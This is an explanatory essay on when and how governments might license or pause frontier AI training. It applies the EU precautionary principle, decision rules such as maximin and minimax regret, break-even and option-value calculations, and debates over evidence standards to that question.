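# When to act and how to act: precautionary triggers and risk rules in licensing or pausing frontier AI

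## What is the difference between deciding to act and deciding how to act?

Precaution, in law and public policy, means acting against a possible harm before science has settled whether the harm is real or how large it is. The idea began in environmental policy, spread to food and public health, and now appears in debates over the most capable AI models, where researchers disagree about how dangerous the models are. A government that takes such a danger seriously has to decide whether to act and, if so, which measure to use, from a research grant to a ban. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a guidance document from the executive arm of the European Union, treats these as separate decisions with separate standards. Whether to act is a political decision, while general rules govern the measures. The Commission was thinking of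 food, chemicals and the environment, and it is an open question whether the same division works for licensing or pausing the training of frontier AI models.

### Frontier models, licences and pauses

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code or operating a computer. There is no agreed threshold for what counts as frontier. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier models by capability and gives no fixed figure for computing power, so the threshold changes with the technology. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill from Representative Obernolte, defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing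 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer.

A model gets its abilities through training. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to reduce the model's errors on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text, images or audio through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. The developer may then deploy the model internally, for its own work, or externally, to customers and the public. It may also publish the weights for anyone to download.

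A licence is permission that a developer must have before taking one of these steps. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes such licensing as government clearance for development, production and marketing, modelled on US regulation of aircraft, medicines and nuclear power. The choice of step matters because a release licence can only hold back a finished model, whereas a training licence can stop a run before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for US-led institutions, outlines a gradual route to a training licence. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Regulators could later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually require companies to get approval for particular runs, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

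A pause is a temporary stop to training, internal use or release, which a government can order or a developer can choose. If a licence is required, the developer must wait for approval before proceeding. Otherwise, it can proceed until someone calls a halt. A developer applies for a training licence before there is any model to test, but a pause can come in the middle of a training run, when there is already a partly trained model to examine.

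### The two decisions

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states are not to cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle leaves open how much evidence a government needs, who should weigh it, and which measures to take.

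The European Commission tried to fill those gaps. In April 1999 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had asked it for clear guidelines on precaution. The Commission also had to reassure trading partners who suspected that precaution was a pretext for keeping their goods out. So its document both defends precaution and sets limits on it. The document is guidance and doesn't change any law.

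In Section 5, the European Commission distinguishes "the political decision to act or not to act as such", which it ties to the factors that trigger recourse to precaution, from how to act, meaning the resulting measures. It repeats the distinction in the conclusion and attaches "crucial importance" to it. The Commission considers the decision to act eminently political, but it requires the measures to comply with principles that apply to all risk management, precautionary or not.

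Politicians do not get a free hand even over the decision to act, because precaution has preconditions. The official summary on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, lists three:

- Someone has identified a potentially harmful effect.
- Scientists have evaluated the available data.
- The evaluation leaves uncertainty that prevents them from determining the risk.

The case for precaution depends on an identified harm, an evaluation of the risk, and scientific uncertainty that remains after the evaluation. If no harm has been identified, there is only unease about something new. If the risk hasn't been evaluated, nobody knows whether the science is uncertain or the minister is just poorly informed. If the evaluation settles the risk, the government is dealing with a known danger, and ordinary safety law is enough.

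The preconditions set no minimum probability. The European Commission holds that a lack of proof of cause and effect, or of a probability estimate, should not justify inaction. It also wants decision-makers to consider the views of a scientific minority with recognised credibility. This standard is permissive, and philosophers of precaution have worked hard on where to set the minimum.

The document does not address AI, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, explicitly extends it to AI. The article says that AI's threat to human survival could "in theory" require precautionary regulation because the scientific debate about that threat remains unsettled. The qualification "in theory" seems right, since an unsettled debate satisfies the third precondition but someone still has to do the work required by the second.

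### Risk assessment and the level of protection

That work is risk assessment, the scientific estimate of what could go wrong, how badly and how likely, with its uncertainties. The European Commission divides it into four steps. Hazard identification names the agent that may cause harm. Hazard characterisation determines the nature and severity of the harm and, where possible, how it increases with the dose. Appraisal of exposure estimates how likely people or the environment are to come into contact with the agent. Risk characterisation combines these findings into an estimate of the probability, frequency and severity of harm. The Commission wants all four steps attempted before anyone acts, but accepts that the attempt will sometimes fail.

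Some steps of risk assessment fit AI better than others. Hazards are easy enough to identify (for example, detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous), and exposure roughly corresponds to who can use the model and under which safeguards. The dose-response step is harder to apply because no established curve relates a test score to the number of people harmed, and the harm also depends on someone wanting the weapon and then building it.

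Risk management means choosing and enforcing measures in light of the risk estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more broadly, for the whole cycle, including identifying and evaluating risks. The European Commission calls the whole cycle "risk analysis" and divides it into assessment, management and communication. Only the narrower use of "risk management" separates estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it.

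The European Commission treats precaution as part of risk management and distinguishes it from the caution scientists use when assessing risk. A toxicologist exercises scientific caution by setting the daily limit for an additive well below the level that harmed laboratory animals. Sometimes researchers suspect that an additive causes harm but have too little data to extrapolate to a limit. Risk managers then decide what to do about the additive, and the Commission counts whatever they do as precaution.

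To decide whether to act, policymakers need a level of protection, meaning how much risk the society is willing to accept. Experiments cannot determine this. Scientists may be able to estimate that an activity carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, but the estimate does not show whether the benefits are worth the risk or whether those who would suffer the disaster have agreed to it. The European Commission therefore ties the political decision to what is acceptable to "the society on which the risk is imposed". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose useless rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

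The Commission puts scientific evaluation first partly to keep the politics honest. Its press release, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), denied that precaution politicises science or promises zero risk, and warned against decisions based on "irrational fears or perceptions". The evaluation is also needed to determine whether precaution is triggered. According to the Communication's section on triggers, its conclusions should show that the desired level of protection could be in jeopardy. This means comparing an uncertain estimate with a standard that somebody has already chosen, so neither a frightening estimate nor a strict standard is enough on its own.

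Frontier AI often lacks an explicit standard for how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies frequently set their risk tolerance implicitly, through policies and practices, although some regulatory regimes define unacceptable risks outright. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the unsolved questions how to define acceptance criteria that connect meaningfully to harms. The US House of Representatives bill contains one attempt: mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. This test sets a level of protection but gives no numerical threshold, and two officials could apply it to the same model and disagree.

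### Rules for the measures

Once a government has decided to act, the European Commission applies five principles to what it does:

- Proportionality: the measure should match the chosen level of protection without aiming at zero risk, and regulators should consider milder measures that protect equally well.
- Non-discrimination: comparable situations get the same treatment and different situations get different treatment, unless there are objective grounds to depart from this.
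- Consistency: the measure should resemble, in scope and nature, those already in force in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
- Costs and benefits: decision-makers compare acting with not acting, over the short and the long term, and count more than money.
- Review: the measure stays while the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society, and regulators re-examine it as new findings arrive.

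None of these rules is specific to precaution. The Commission says they still apply when a regulator's evidence is thin. But judges enforce them lightly. Where an EU institution has broad discretion, the Court of Justice looks only for a manifest error, a misuse of power or a manifest overstepping of the institution's limits.

The European Commission adds that a measure may assign the burden of proof, meaning that one party must produce the evidence and loses if it falls short. Laws on medicines, pesticides and food additives already place this burden on companies by requiring prior approval. The legislator treats the substance as hazardous until the company has done the research to show otherwise. A licence for frontier models would work the same way. But the Commission declined to place the burden on companies as a general rule, and wanted authorities to consider doing so case by case.

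### Where the decision to act sits in the text

Readers of the Communication often miss that doing nothing counts as a response. The European Commission wrote that "the decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right", and it included funding a research programme and informing the public among the possible precautionary actions. A government can therefore conclude that the preconditions hold, consider the matter carefully, and leave the activity alone. Unlike a government that never examined the question, it has made a decision that it can be asked to defend.

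The layout of Section 5 also complicates the scheme. The section is meant to cover two distinct aspects, the political decision whether to act and the measures taken, so its subsections should separate them. Subsection 5.1 covers the triggering factors, but the passage headed "The decision whether or not to act" is 5.2.1, part of the subsection on measures.

This may just be careless drafting, since the conclusion restates the division clearly. But the passage describes the "appropriate response" as the result of a political decision, and that decision would cover how strong the response is as well as whether there is one. On that reading there are three elements: a trigger, a political judgement about how to respond, and rules that limit the response. The political judgement partly determines the choice of measure, which is one reason scholars dispute whether the division holds.

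### One trigger, four responses

Suppose that a developer is halfway through training a model. Its own testers and some outside specialists ask the unfinished model for help with the steps of making a biological weapon. Some answers are good and some are wrong, and the testers cannot tell whether the model would help an amateur more than a library would. The possible harm is of a kind that the US House of Representatives bill counts as catastrophic, namely help with a weapon, beyond what is publicly available, that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The case therefore has an identified harm, an evaluation, and uncertainty that the evaluation could not remove. If the government's level of protection also allows little risk of this kind, the trigger is met, and at least four responses are open.

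The government could fund research, such as a trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks, some with the model and some without. This costs little and places no restrictions on anyone. But training continues in the meantime, and the model may be finished and in use before the results come in.

It could instead attach a condition to a release licence that lets the developer complete the training but not offer the model to the public until it has shown that its safeguards block this kind of help. The developer would then bear the burden of proof. Non-discrimination would require the same condition for a rival's model with the same results. The condition protects well against outside users but poorly against staff or thieves who copy the weights. If the developer plans to publish the weights, release may be the last useful moment to act, since nobody can recall a downloaded file.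 The European Commission makes a similar point about harms that surface years after exposure, which authorities can prevent only at the time of exposure.

A pause in training goes further by stopping the model from gaining abilities while testers work, but it also idles expensive chips and may let competitors pass. Review matters most for a pause. European Commission guidance ties provisional measures to the progress of knowledge rather than to a date, so a ninety-day pause with no research attached would fit it badly. A pause also raises a problem that food regulators seldom face, because testers can keep examining the paused model but the pause itself produces no evidence about what the remaining training would add.

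Finally, the government could ban the model, or all models above a certain size. The European Commission says a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. To defend a ban here, the government would have to argue that no milder measure would achieve the level of protection it has chosen, and it would have to keep the ban under review.

The test results are identical in all four cases, so the choice of measure must depend on the level of protection, the available alternatives and the costs. An objection to the measure is therefore separate from an objection to the trigger. A developer that complains that a ban would hand the market to its rivals may be right about the cost, but that doesn't affect whether the trigger has been met. If the developer shows instead that the specialists marked the answers wrongly, it undermines the trigger, and the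 precautionary case for any of the measures, even the research grant, has to be made again.

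## How much evidence of possible harm is enough to act?

The testers in the last example could not tell whether a half-trained model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Their results still satisfied the European Commission's preconditions for precaution, which set no minimum level of evidence. Philosophers and economists have tried to set one, and most make it depend on how bad the harm would be and what the government plans to do about it. Evidence too weak to justify a ban may therefore be enough to justify a research grant.

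### Harm, knowledge and remedy

There are more than 20 definitions of the precautionary principle, as Kaivanto (2025) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, but most of them share a structure. The philosopher Per Sandin took it apart in 1999, and Neil Manson did so again in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, set out Manson's three parts:

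- Damage condition: the harm that the activity might cause.
- Knowledge condition: how much anyone must know about the causal link between the activity and the harm.
- Remedy: what to do once both conditions hold, from funding research on alternatives to stopping the activity.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel calls the harm, the evidence for it, and the response a tripod, and treats all three as adjustable. One version of the principle would ban any activity that might cause irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and would then call only for replacing the activity with a feasible substitute, if one exists. Only the first version would stop a training run on suspicion alone.

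The harm condition determines which models a pause would cover. The Wingspread Statement, drafted by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in the United States in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment. Almost every widely used model would meet that condition, because its electricity use alone poses some threat to the environment. The House of Representatives bill's threshold for catastrophic harm would exclude most of these models. A condition limited to human extinction would exclude even a model that helped someone kill a million people.

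The knowledge condition can be as weak as bare possibility. Manson called the version that combines bare possibility with a catastrophic harm the "catastrophe principle", and he thought it failed for the same reason as Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended Christian belief as a precaution against hell, but for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe as a precaution. Similarly, a pause might prevent a catastrophe, or it might cause one by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. If bare possibility is enough to justify precaution, it justifies both pausing and not pausing.

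*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* comes close to this version. It bases a duty to regulate AI's extinction risk on general agreement that the probability is above zero, and it acknowledges that most experts who warn of the danger do not call it likely. The article also cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is stronger evidence than a bare possibility, but it measures opinion. It may be enough to justify a duty to regulate in some way, but a pause would need more evidence.

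Turner and Hartzell point out that requiring strong evidence of harm stops the precautionary principle from applying where the science is uncertain, which is where it is needed. If regulators waited for a trial in which novices used the model to make a pathogen, the trial would already have shown the danger and they would no longer need precaution. Requiring a plausible threat is a middle standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible when there are scientific arguments for it, such as a coherent explanation or a good analogy, even if it is very unlikely. EU judges set a similar minimum in the Pfizer case, where they ruled out measures against purely hypothetical risks.

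How much evidence is enough also depends on which mistake is worse. A scientist who reports a link that does not exist puts a falsehood into the literature, so researchers normally guard hardest against false positives. But a regulator who misses a real danger may get people killed, so many philosophers of precaution conclude that regulators should tolerate more false alarms than scientists do. The European Environment Agency similarly matches different strengths of evidence to different purposes.

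The remedy is also vague. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between four responses: abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm if it occurs, and repairing the damage afterwards. An AI developer could correspondingly not train the model, train it to refuse questions about weapons, help pay for vaccine stockpiles, or set up a compensation fund for victims. Of these options, only not training the model resembles a pause, and the fund would be useless if humanity went extinct.

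Steel argues for proportionality, meaning that a more aggressive precaution requires a more plausible or more severe threat. The economist Alan Randall adds that the more likely a remedy is to produce new evidence, the less evidence regulators should need before using it. On that view, a pause with a testing programme requires less evidence than a pause without one.

It also matters who has to supply the evidence. Kaivanto treats the Rio Declaration as the model of weak precaution because the declaration assigns the burden of proof to nobody. Under strong precaution, such as the Wingspread Statement, whoever proposes the activity bears the burden. Under a "super-strong" form, the activity may not proceed until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto notes that this is a higher standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. No developer could meet it for a general-purpose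 model, so a pause that could be lifted only on those terms would amount to a ban.

A milder version requires the developer to show safety only up to some threshold. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri pointed out that this also gives the developer a reason to run the tests. If a model counts as safe until somebody proves otherwise, its developer may prefer not to test it.

### Guarding against the worst case

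Some philosophers would set probabilities aside when nobody can estimate them. Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The rule is far too cautious to use for every decision. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 15 to avoid getting 5 instead of 6.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, proposed in 2006 to restrict it. Borrowing from John Rawls, he allowed maximin only under four conditions:

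- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The rejected options have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

For frontier AI, the first condition plausibly holds for human extinction, though less so for cyberattacks, which have a track record. Extinction is unacceptable, but researchers dispute whether it is a realistic possibility. The second condition causes the most trouble for advocates of a pause, because it requires people to care relatively little about any medicines and economic growth the models would bring. That is hard to believe about a permanent pause, though easy enough about a six-month one. But a six-month pause guarantees very little, so the pauses that best fit the second condition give the weakest protection.

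Steel instead objects that Gardiner's core case gives no direction once the precaution becomes expensive or unreliable. In his paraphrase, Gardiner's conditions require a precaution that costs next to nothing and is sure to prevent the catastrophe, which almost any decision rule would recommend. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further and denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases.

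Minimax regret, another rule that scholars have proposed for precaution, can give the opposite advice to maximin. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and the best that any option would have yielded in the same circumstances. The decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson demonstrated the conflict with a dying lake and a chemical treatment that might save it, prove unnecessary or fail. A pause has the same structure. Let a catastrophe cost 1,000 and a pause cost 5:

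| | Only a pause prevents the catastrophe | There is no danger | The catastrophe comes anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | −5 | −5 | −1,005 |
| Continue | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

Under maximin the developer continues, because the worst outcome is −1,000 if it continues and −1,005 if it pauses. Under minimax regret it pauses, because its regret is at most 5 if it pauses but could reach 995 if it continues. The maximin answer looks absurd, and it comes entirely from the last column, where the catastrophe happens whatever this developer does, for instance because a rival causes it. Gardiner's conditions rule out that answer, since pausing doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, but they then offer no guidance on a pause that might fail, as most real pauses might.

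Both rules also need a list of what could happen. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, object to sorting scenarios into possible and impossible, and instead give each one a degree of membership between 0 and 1. They check whether the established rules still give sensible recommendations when scenarios are weighted this way. Weighted minimax regret passes all of their checks, but weighted maximin often fails. One check is that if a rule already recommends the best action for some scenario, it should still recommend that action when the scenario gains weight. A regulator using a rule that fails this check could switch from favouring a pause to opposing it because the danger looked more credible.

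### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, a US legal scholar, made the best-known case against precaution in "The Paralyzing Principle" (2002), an article in the magazine *Regulation*. He described versions of the principle ranging from weak ones, to which no reasonable person could object, to strong ones, which would require fundamentally rethinking regulatory policy. The strong version he attacked requires regulators to act on any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Because regulation carries possible risks of its own, Sunstein concluded that this version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Applied to AI, it would rule out training and also a pause in training, since a pause might delay a medicine.

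Weak versions of the precautionary principle avoid the contradiction, but Sunstein thought them trivial because everyone already complies with them. Steel calls the combined argument, that the principle is either contradictory or trivial, the dilemma objection. The charge of triviality is easier to answer, because people have often treated missing proof as a reason to wait, as they did with asbestos and lung disease. According to Steel, even weak precaution excludes decision rules that delay action until probabilities are known. A policy of imposing no licence conditions until someone has measured the probability of an AI catastrophe would therefore violate even the weak principle.

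The objection that the precautionary principle contradicts itself is harder to answer. Some defenders set a minimum level of evidence below which the principle does not apply. Steel rejects this solution because the harms of the precaution may meet the same minimum. He instead divides proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the same precaution it is used to justify. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the first test. To choose a version, regulators set a safety target and then adopt the least demanding knowledge condition that keeps the principle consistent.

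Steel's procedure might apply to a pause as follows. If the knowledge condition is only that catastrophe is possible, it cannot justify the pause, because the pause could possibly lead to catastrophe too. Regulators therefore raise the condition to a plausible mechanism backed by test results. The half-trained model arguably meets this condition, because some of its answers about weapons were good. If it is only speculation that a more dangerous developer would overtake the paused one, this version of the precautionary principle consistently supports the pause, unless a less burdensome measure, such as a release condition, reaches the same safety target. If the evidence about the rival is equally good, this version cannot justify a pause by one developer alone, and regulators have to look for a measure that covers both.

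This seems the best reply to Sunstein, though it requires advocates of a pause to provide evidence about the pause as well as the model. Gardiner's reply is simpler. His rule applies only when the cautious option guarantees an acceptable outcome, so it can never justify a precaution that might itself end in catastrophe. Steel thinks this avoids the contradiction but makes the rule trivial, since critics already accept precautions that are cheap and sure to work, and say that real policy involves hard trade-offs. Sunstein himself has endorsed a narrower precautionary principle.

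Martin Peterson, another philosopher, claimed in 2006 to have proved that every serious version of precaution conflicts with reasonable conditions for rational choice. Randall replies that the proof assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least their relative likelihoods. Nobody has these for frontier AI, and a regulator who did would need precaution much less.

### What caution would cost

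Critics' logical argument against precaution in AI policy is weaker than their argument that caution sacrifices benefits and that those losses are easy to overlook. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, points to AI's contributions to vaccine development and to modelling how proteins fold. When a patient dies because a drug arrived a year late, nobody reports the delay as the cause. Sunstein suspects that precaution appeals to people partly because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than they value equal gains, which leads them to pay less attention to forgone benefits.

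The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. It drew on Adam Thierer, who would allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that the experiments will seriously harm society. Kaivanto regards the foundation's position as a mirror image of super-strong precaution.

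The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) makes a narrower complaint. Regulators developed their risk frameworks for older AI models that analyse large datasets, and the paper argues that these frameworks suit language models badly. It favours rules for specific applications. This argument is especially strong against a pause, because pausing a general-purpose model holds back its use in drug research as well as in weapons. Frontier models may also help people defend against the dangers that AI creates, in which case a pause would also remove a safeguard.

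Defenders of precaution usually answer critics with historical cases. Steel examined cases that critics call excessive and found that there had often been no regulation, or only mild and reversible regulation. In one case, the United States required a warning label on products containing saccharin. This record supports reporting duties and release conditions better than it supports a pause, which is much more burdensome than a label.

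The critics' argument is weakest where the harm is irreversible, because dealing with problems later assumes that people will still be able to deal with them. Rules on applications also come too late for a model that does damage during training or inside the company, before it has any application. So the critics have a good case against precaution as a general attitude to AI, but a weaker one against a measure aimed at a specific irreversible harm.

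### A break-even rule

The simplest way to compare the two sides is to express them in the same units. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, r the share of that loss that the measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure, including forgone benefits. A government should then act if

p × L × r > C.

A measure is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above C / (L × r), where C is the cost of the measure, L is the possible loss and r is the share of that loss the measure would avert. Suppose a pause costs $2 billion and would avert half of a possible $1 trillion loss. The break-even probability is $2 billion divided by $500 billion, or 0.4%.

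The break-even probability of 0.4% is low, which shows why proof of harm is the wrong standard when losses are large. A government that waited until harm was more likely than not would be waiting for a probability 125 times higher than it needed. But the break-even probability is sensitive to r, the share of the loss that a pause averts, which gets less attention than p, the probability of harm. If rivals carry on and the pause averts only 5% of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 4%. If the pause makes matters worse, r is negative and no probability of harm is high enough to justify pausing.

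The rule has at least three weaknesses. The most obvious is that nobody knows p. If credible estimates range from 0.01% to 5%, some fall below the 0.4% threshold and others above it, so the rule can support either pausing or not pausing. Treating every outcome as equally likely would invent precision, which Hansson warns creates an illusion of control. The rule is more useful for making the disagreement explicit, because anyone who opposes this pause must either believe that p is below 0.4% or dispute L, r or C.

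The rule fails in another way when the harm is extinction. If each life is worth $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80 quadrillion, and the break-even probability for the same pause drops to one in 20 million. The rule then works like the catastrophe principle, because almost any measure with a slight chance of helping would pass, and so would many of the opposite measures. The valuation is doubtful too. Economists infer the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, and they have no comparable payments for insurance against the death of everyone.

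The rule also adds up costs and losses without regard to who bears them. A pause might deprive a developer of profits and patients in other countries of a treatment, while most of the protection goes to people who would never have used the model or the treatment. A developer that trains a dangerous model keeps the revenue and imposes the risk on everyone else. Two policies with the same total can therefore differ greatly in fairness, however accurately p is calculated.

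Not everyone agrees that a 1% chance of losing 1,000 should count the same as a certain loss of 10. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the best foundation for precaution is risk-avoidance, meaning that people may reasonably give extra weight to worse scenarios even when they know the exact probabilities. A risk-avoiding government would act below the 0.4% threshold, and how far below would depend on its level of protection.

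### The value of waiting

The break-even rule treats the decision as one made only once, but a government or a developer can often wait, learn something and decide later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that being able to wait has extra value when the outcomes are uncertain, information may arrive, and at least one option is irreversible. For example, an owner who leaves a rainforest standing this year can still log it next year, but a logged rainforest is almost impossible to restore. This extra value is called the quasi-option value, and a decision-maker should add it to the value of the reversible option. Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year, showing that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages biases decisions towards the irreversible step.

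In a hypothetical case, a developer has a partly trained model with a 2% chance of turning out dangerous. Finishing the training brings a benefit of 30 either way, but causes an irreversible loss of 1,000 if the model is dangerous. The developer can finish now, or spend 5 on a delay to test the model and finish only if it passes. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The last column uses a worse test, which catches only 20% of dangerous models.

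| | Train now | Delay, 80% test | Delay, 20% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the training goes ahead | 100% | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| Chance that a dangerous model goes ahead | 2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Expected benefit | 30 | 26.6 | 26.9 |
| Expected loss | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Net value | 10 | 17.6 | 5.9 |

With the 80% test, the probability that a model is dangerous and passes is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%, and the probability that it is safe and passes is 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2%. The total probability of passing is therefore 88.6%. Multiplying this by the benefit of 30 gives 26.6, and subtracting the expected loss of 4 and the 5 lost to delay leaves 17.6.

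Training now is worth 10 and never training is worth zero, so an official who compared only those two options would approve the run and miss the better choice, which is to test first. The break-even rule gives the same answer if C includes every cost of testing. The test averts 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 16 of expected loss. It costs 5 in delay and about 3.4 in lost benefits from models that fail it, so the net gain is about 7.6, the difference between 17.6 and 10.

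With the test that catches 20% of dangerous models, the same delay is worth 5.9, which is less than training now. Delay becomes the better choice once the test catches more than about 41% of them. Delaying without testing is worth only 5, because the developer bears the loss from delay and learns nothing. The quality of the evidence a pause will produce can therefore matter more to the decision than how alarming the existing evidence is. But nobody can directly measure a test's catch rate for catastrophic models, because there is no collection of known catastrophic models to try it on.

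The case also shows that waiting is worthwhile only because training might cause irreversible harm. If the harm came slowly enough for the developer to withdraw a failed model before any damage, the developer could train and test at the same time, avoid the loss from delay and end up with 22.6.

Economists have found limits to the argument for caution. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke note that failing to act can also be irreversible, as when greenhouse gases accumulate for a century. Delaying an AI model is likewise irreversible for people who die before its benefits arrive. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich showed in 2000 that the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. People who expect to know more later can also adapt better later, so they may be able to take more risk now. In their model of harm that accumulates, greater scientific uncertainty justifies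 stronger prevention today only if people's prudence, a measure of how much they set aside against future uncertainty, is more than twice their aversion to risk. Under the common assumption of constant relative risk aversion, this requires a coefficient of risk aversion below one, and economists often assume a higher figure.

### When a pause would be worth most

Philosophers have recently applied similar reasoning to the most extreme case, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary human mortality. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that everyone will die if anyone builds such a system. Bostrom replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in the AI newsletter *Import AI 445*, Clark 2026).

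The argument depends on a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people who already exist count. To use invented numbers, suppose that a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 400 with it. Building it raises her expected years if the chance that it kills her is below 90%. If each extra year is worth less to her than the one before, the tolerable risk is lower. With value proportional to the square root of the years, it is about 68%, which is still very high. Bostrom's models include diminishing value, progress in safety and discounting of the future, and he finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

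On this view, delay is still worthwhile if it reduces the risk fast enough. Roughly 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a year's delay saves more existing people than it loses only if it cuts that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points (ignoring the extra year that everyone else gets to live). Safety research might reduce the risk that quickly for a while and then slow down. For many settings of its models, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. A late pause lets testers study the actual system. The paper also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, which corresponds to a negative r in the break-even rule.

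The conclusion is only as strong as the person-affecting view. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will count extinction as a far greater loss than the deaths of those now alive, and will accept a longer delay to avoid it. Even existing people care about more than their own lifespans. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one objection was that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply was that this is true, and that concern for children favours a later date, other things equal, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, classes the paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom set out to analyse only one element of ethics, so his result is better read as a measure of what people alive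 today lose through delay than as advice to a government.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide without knowing any of these quantities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", a choice between acting too early and waiting too long, which arises because AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. This differs from the standard case for waiting, in which the owner who postpones logging keeps the forest, because developers go on training AI models while a government postpones its decision.

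Kaivanto models a similar choice with signal detection theory, which engineers developed to separate real signals from noise. The model compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking an innovation with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should intervene at once if wrongly allowing it would be much worse, let it proceed if wrongly blocking it would be much worse, and wait and monitor in between. The width of this middle range depends on how well scientists can distinguish harmful innovations from harmless ones. When they cannot do so at all, or the public does not trust them to, the middle range disappears and the decision depends only on which mistake seems worse. Interest groups that estimate the losses differently then take opposite extreme positions, as happens in much of the argument about pausing AI.

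In 2025 two groups of researchers disputed what it means to base AI policy on evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper and colleagues warned that demanding a high standard of evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as it was for tobacco companies, and that the companies under scrutiny hold much of the relevant information. They recommended rules designed to uncover evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, writing in *Science*, argued that policy should be based on evidence but should also help produce it faster, for example through testing before release and protection for independent researchers.

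The two groups therefore agree on more than the dispute suggests. A duty to test a model and report the results costs little and is easy to reverse, so both Steel's proportionality and the break-even rule require only modest evidence of harm to justify it. The results would also give a government some of the evidence it needs to judge whether a pause is justified, although evidence about what rivals would do during one has to come from elsewhere.

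## What can serve as a trigger for licensing or pausing frontier AI?

A law or company policy needs a condition that someone can check, not just an instruction to act on "enough evidence". The five main candidates for frontier AI are the computation used in training, the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, an incident, and a developer's failure to rule out a danger.

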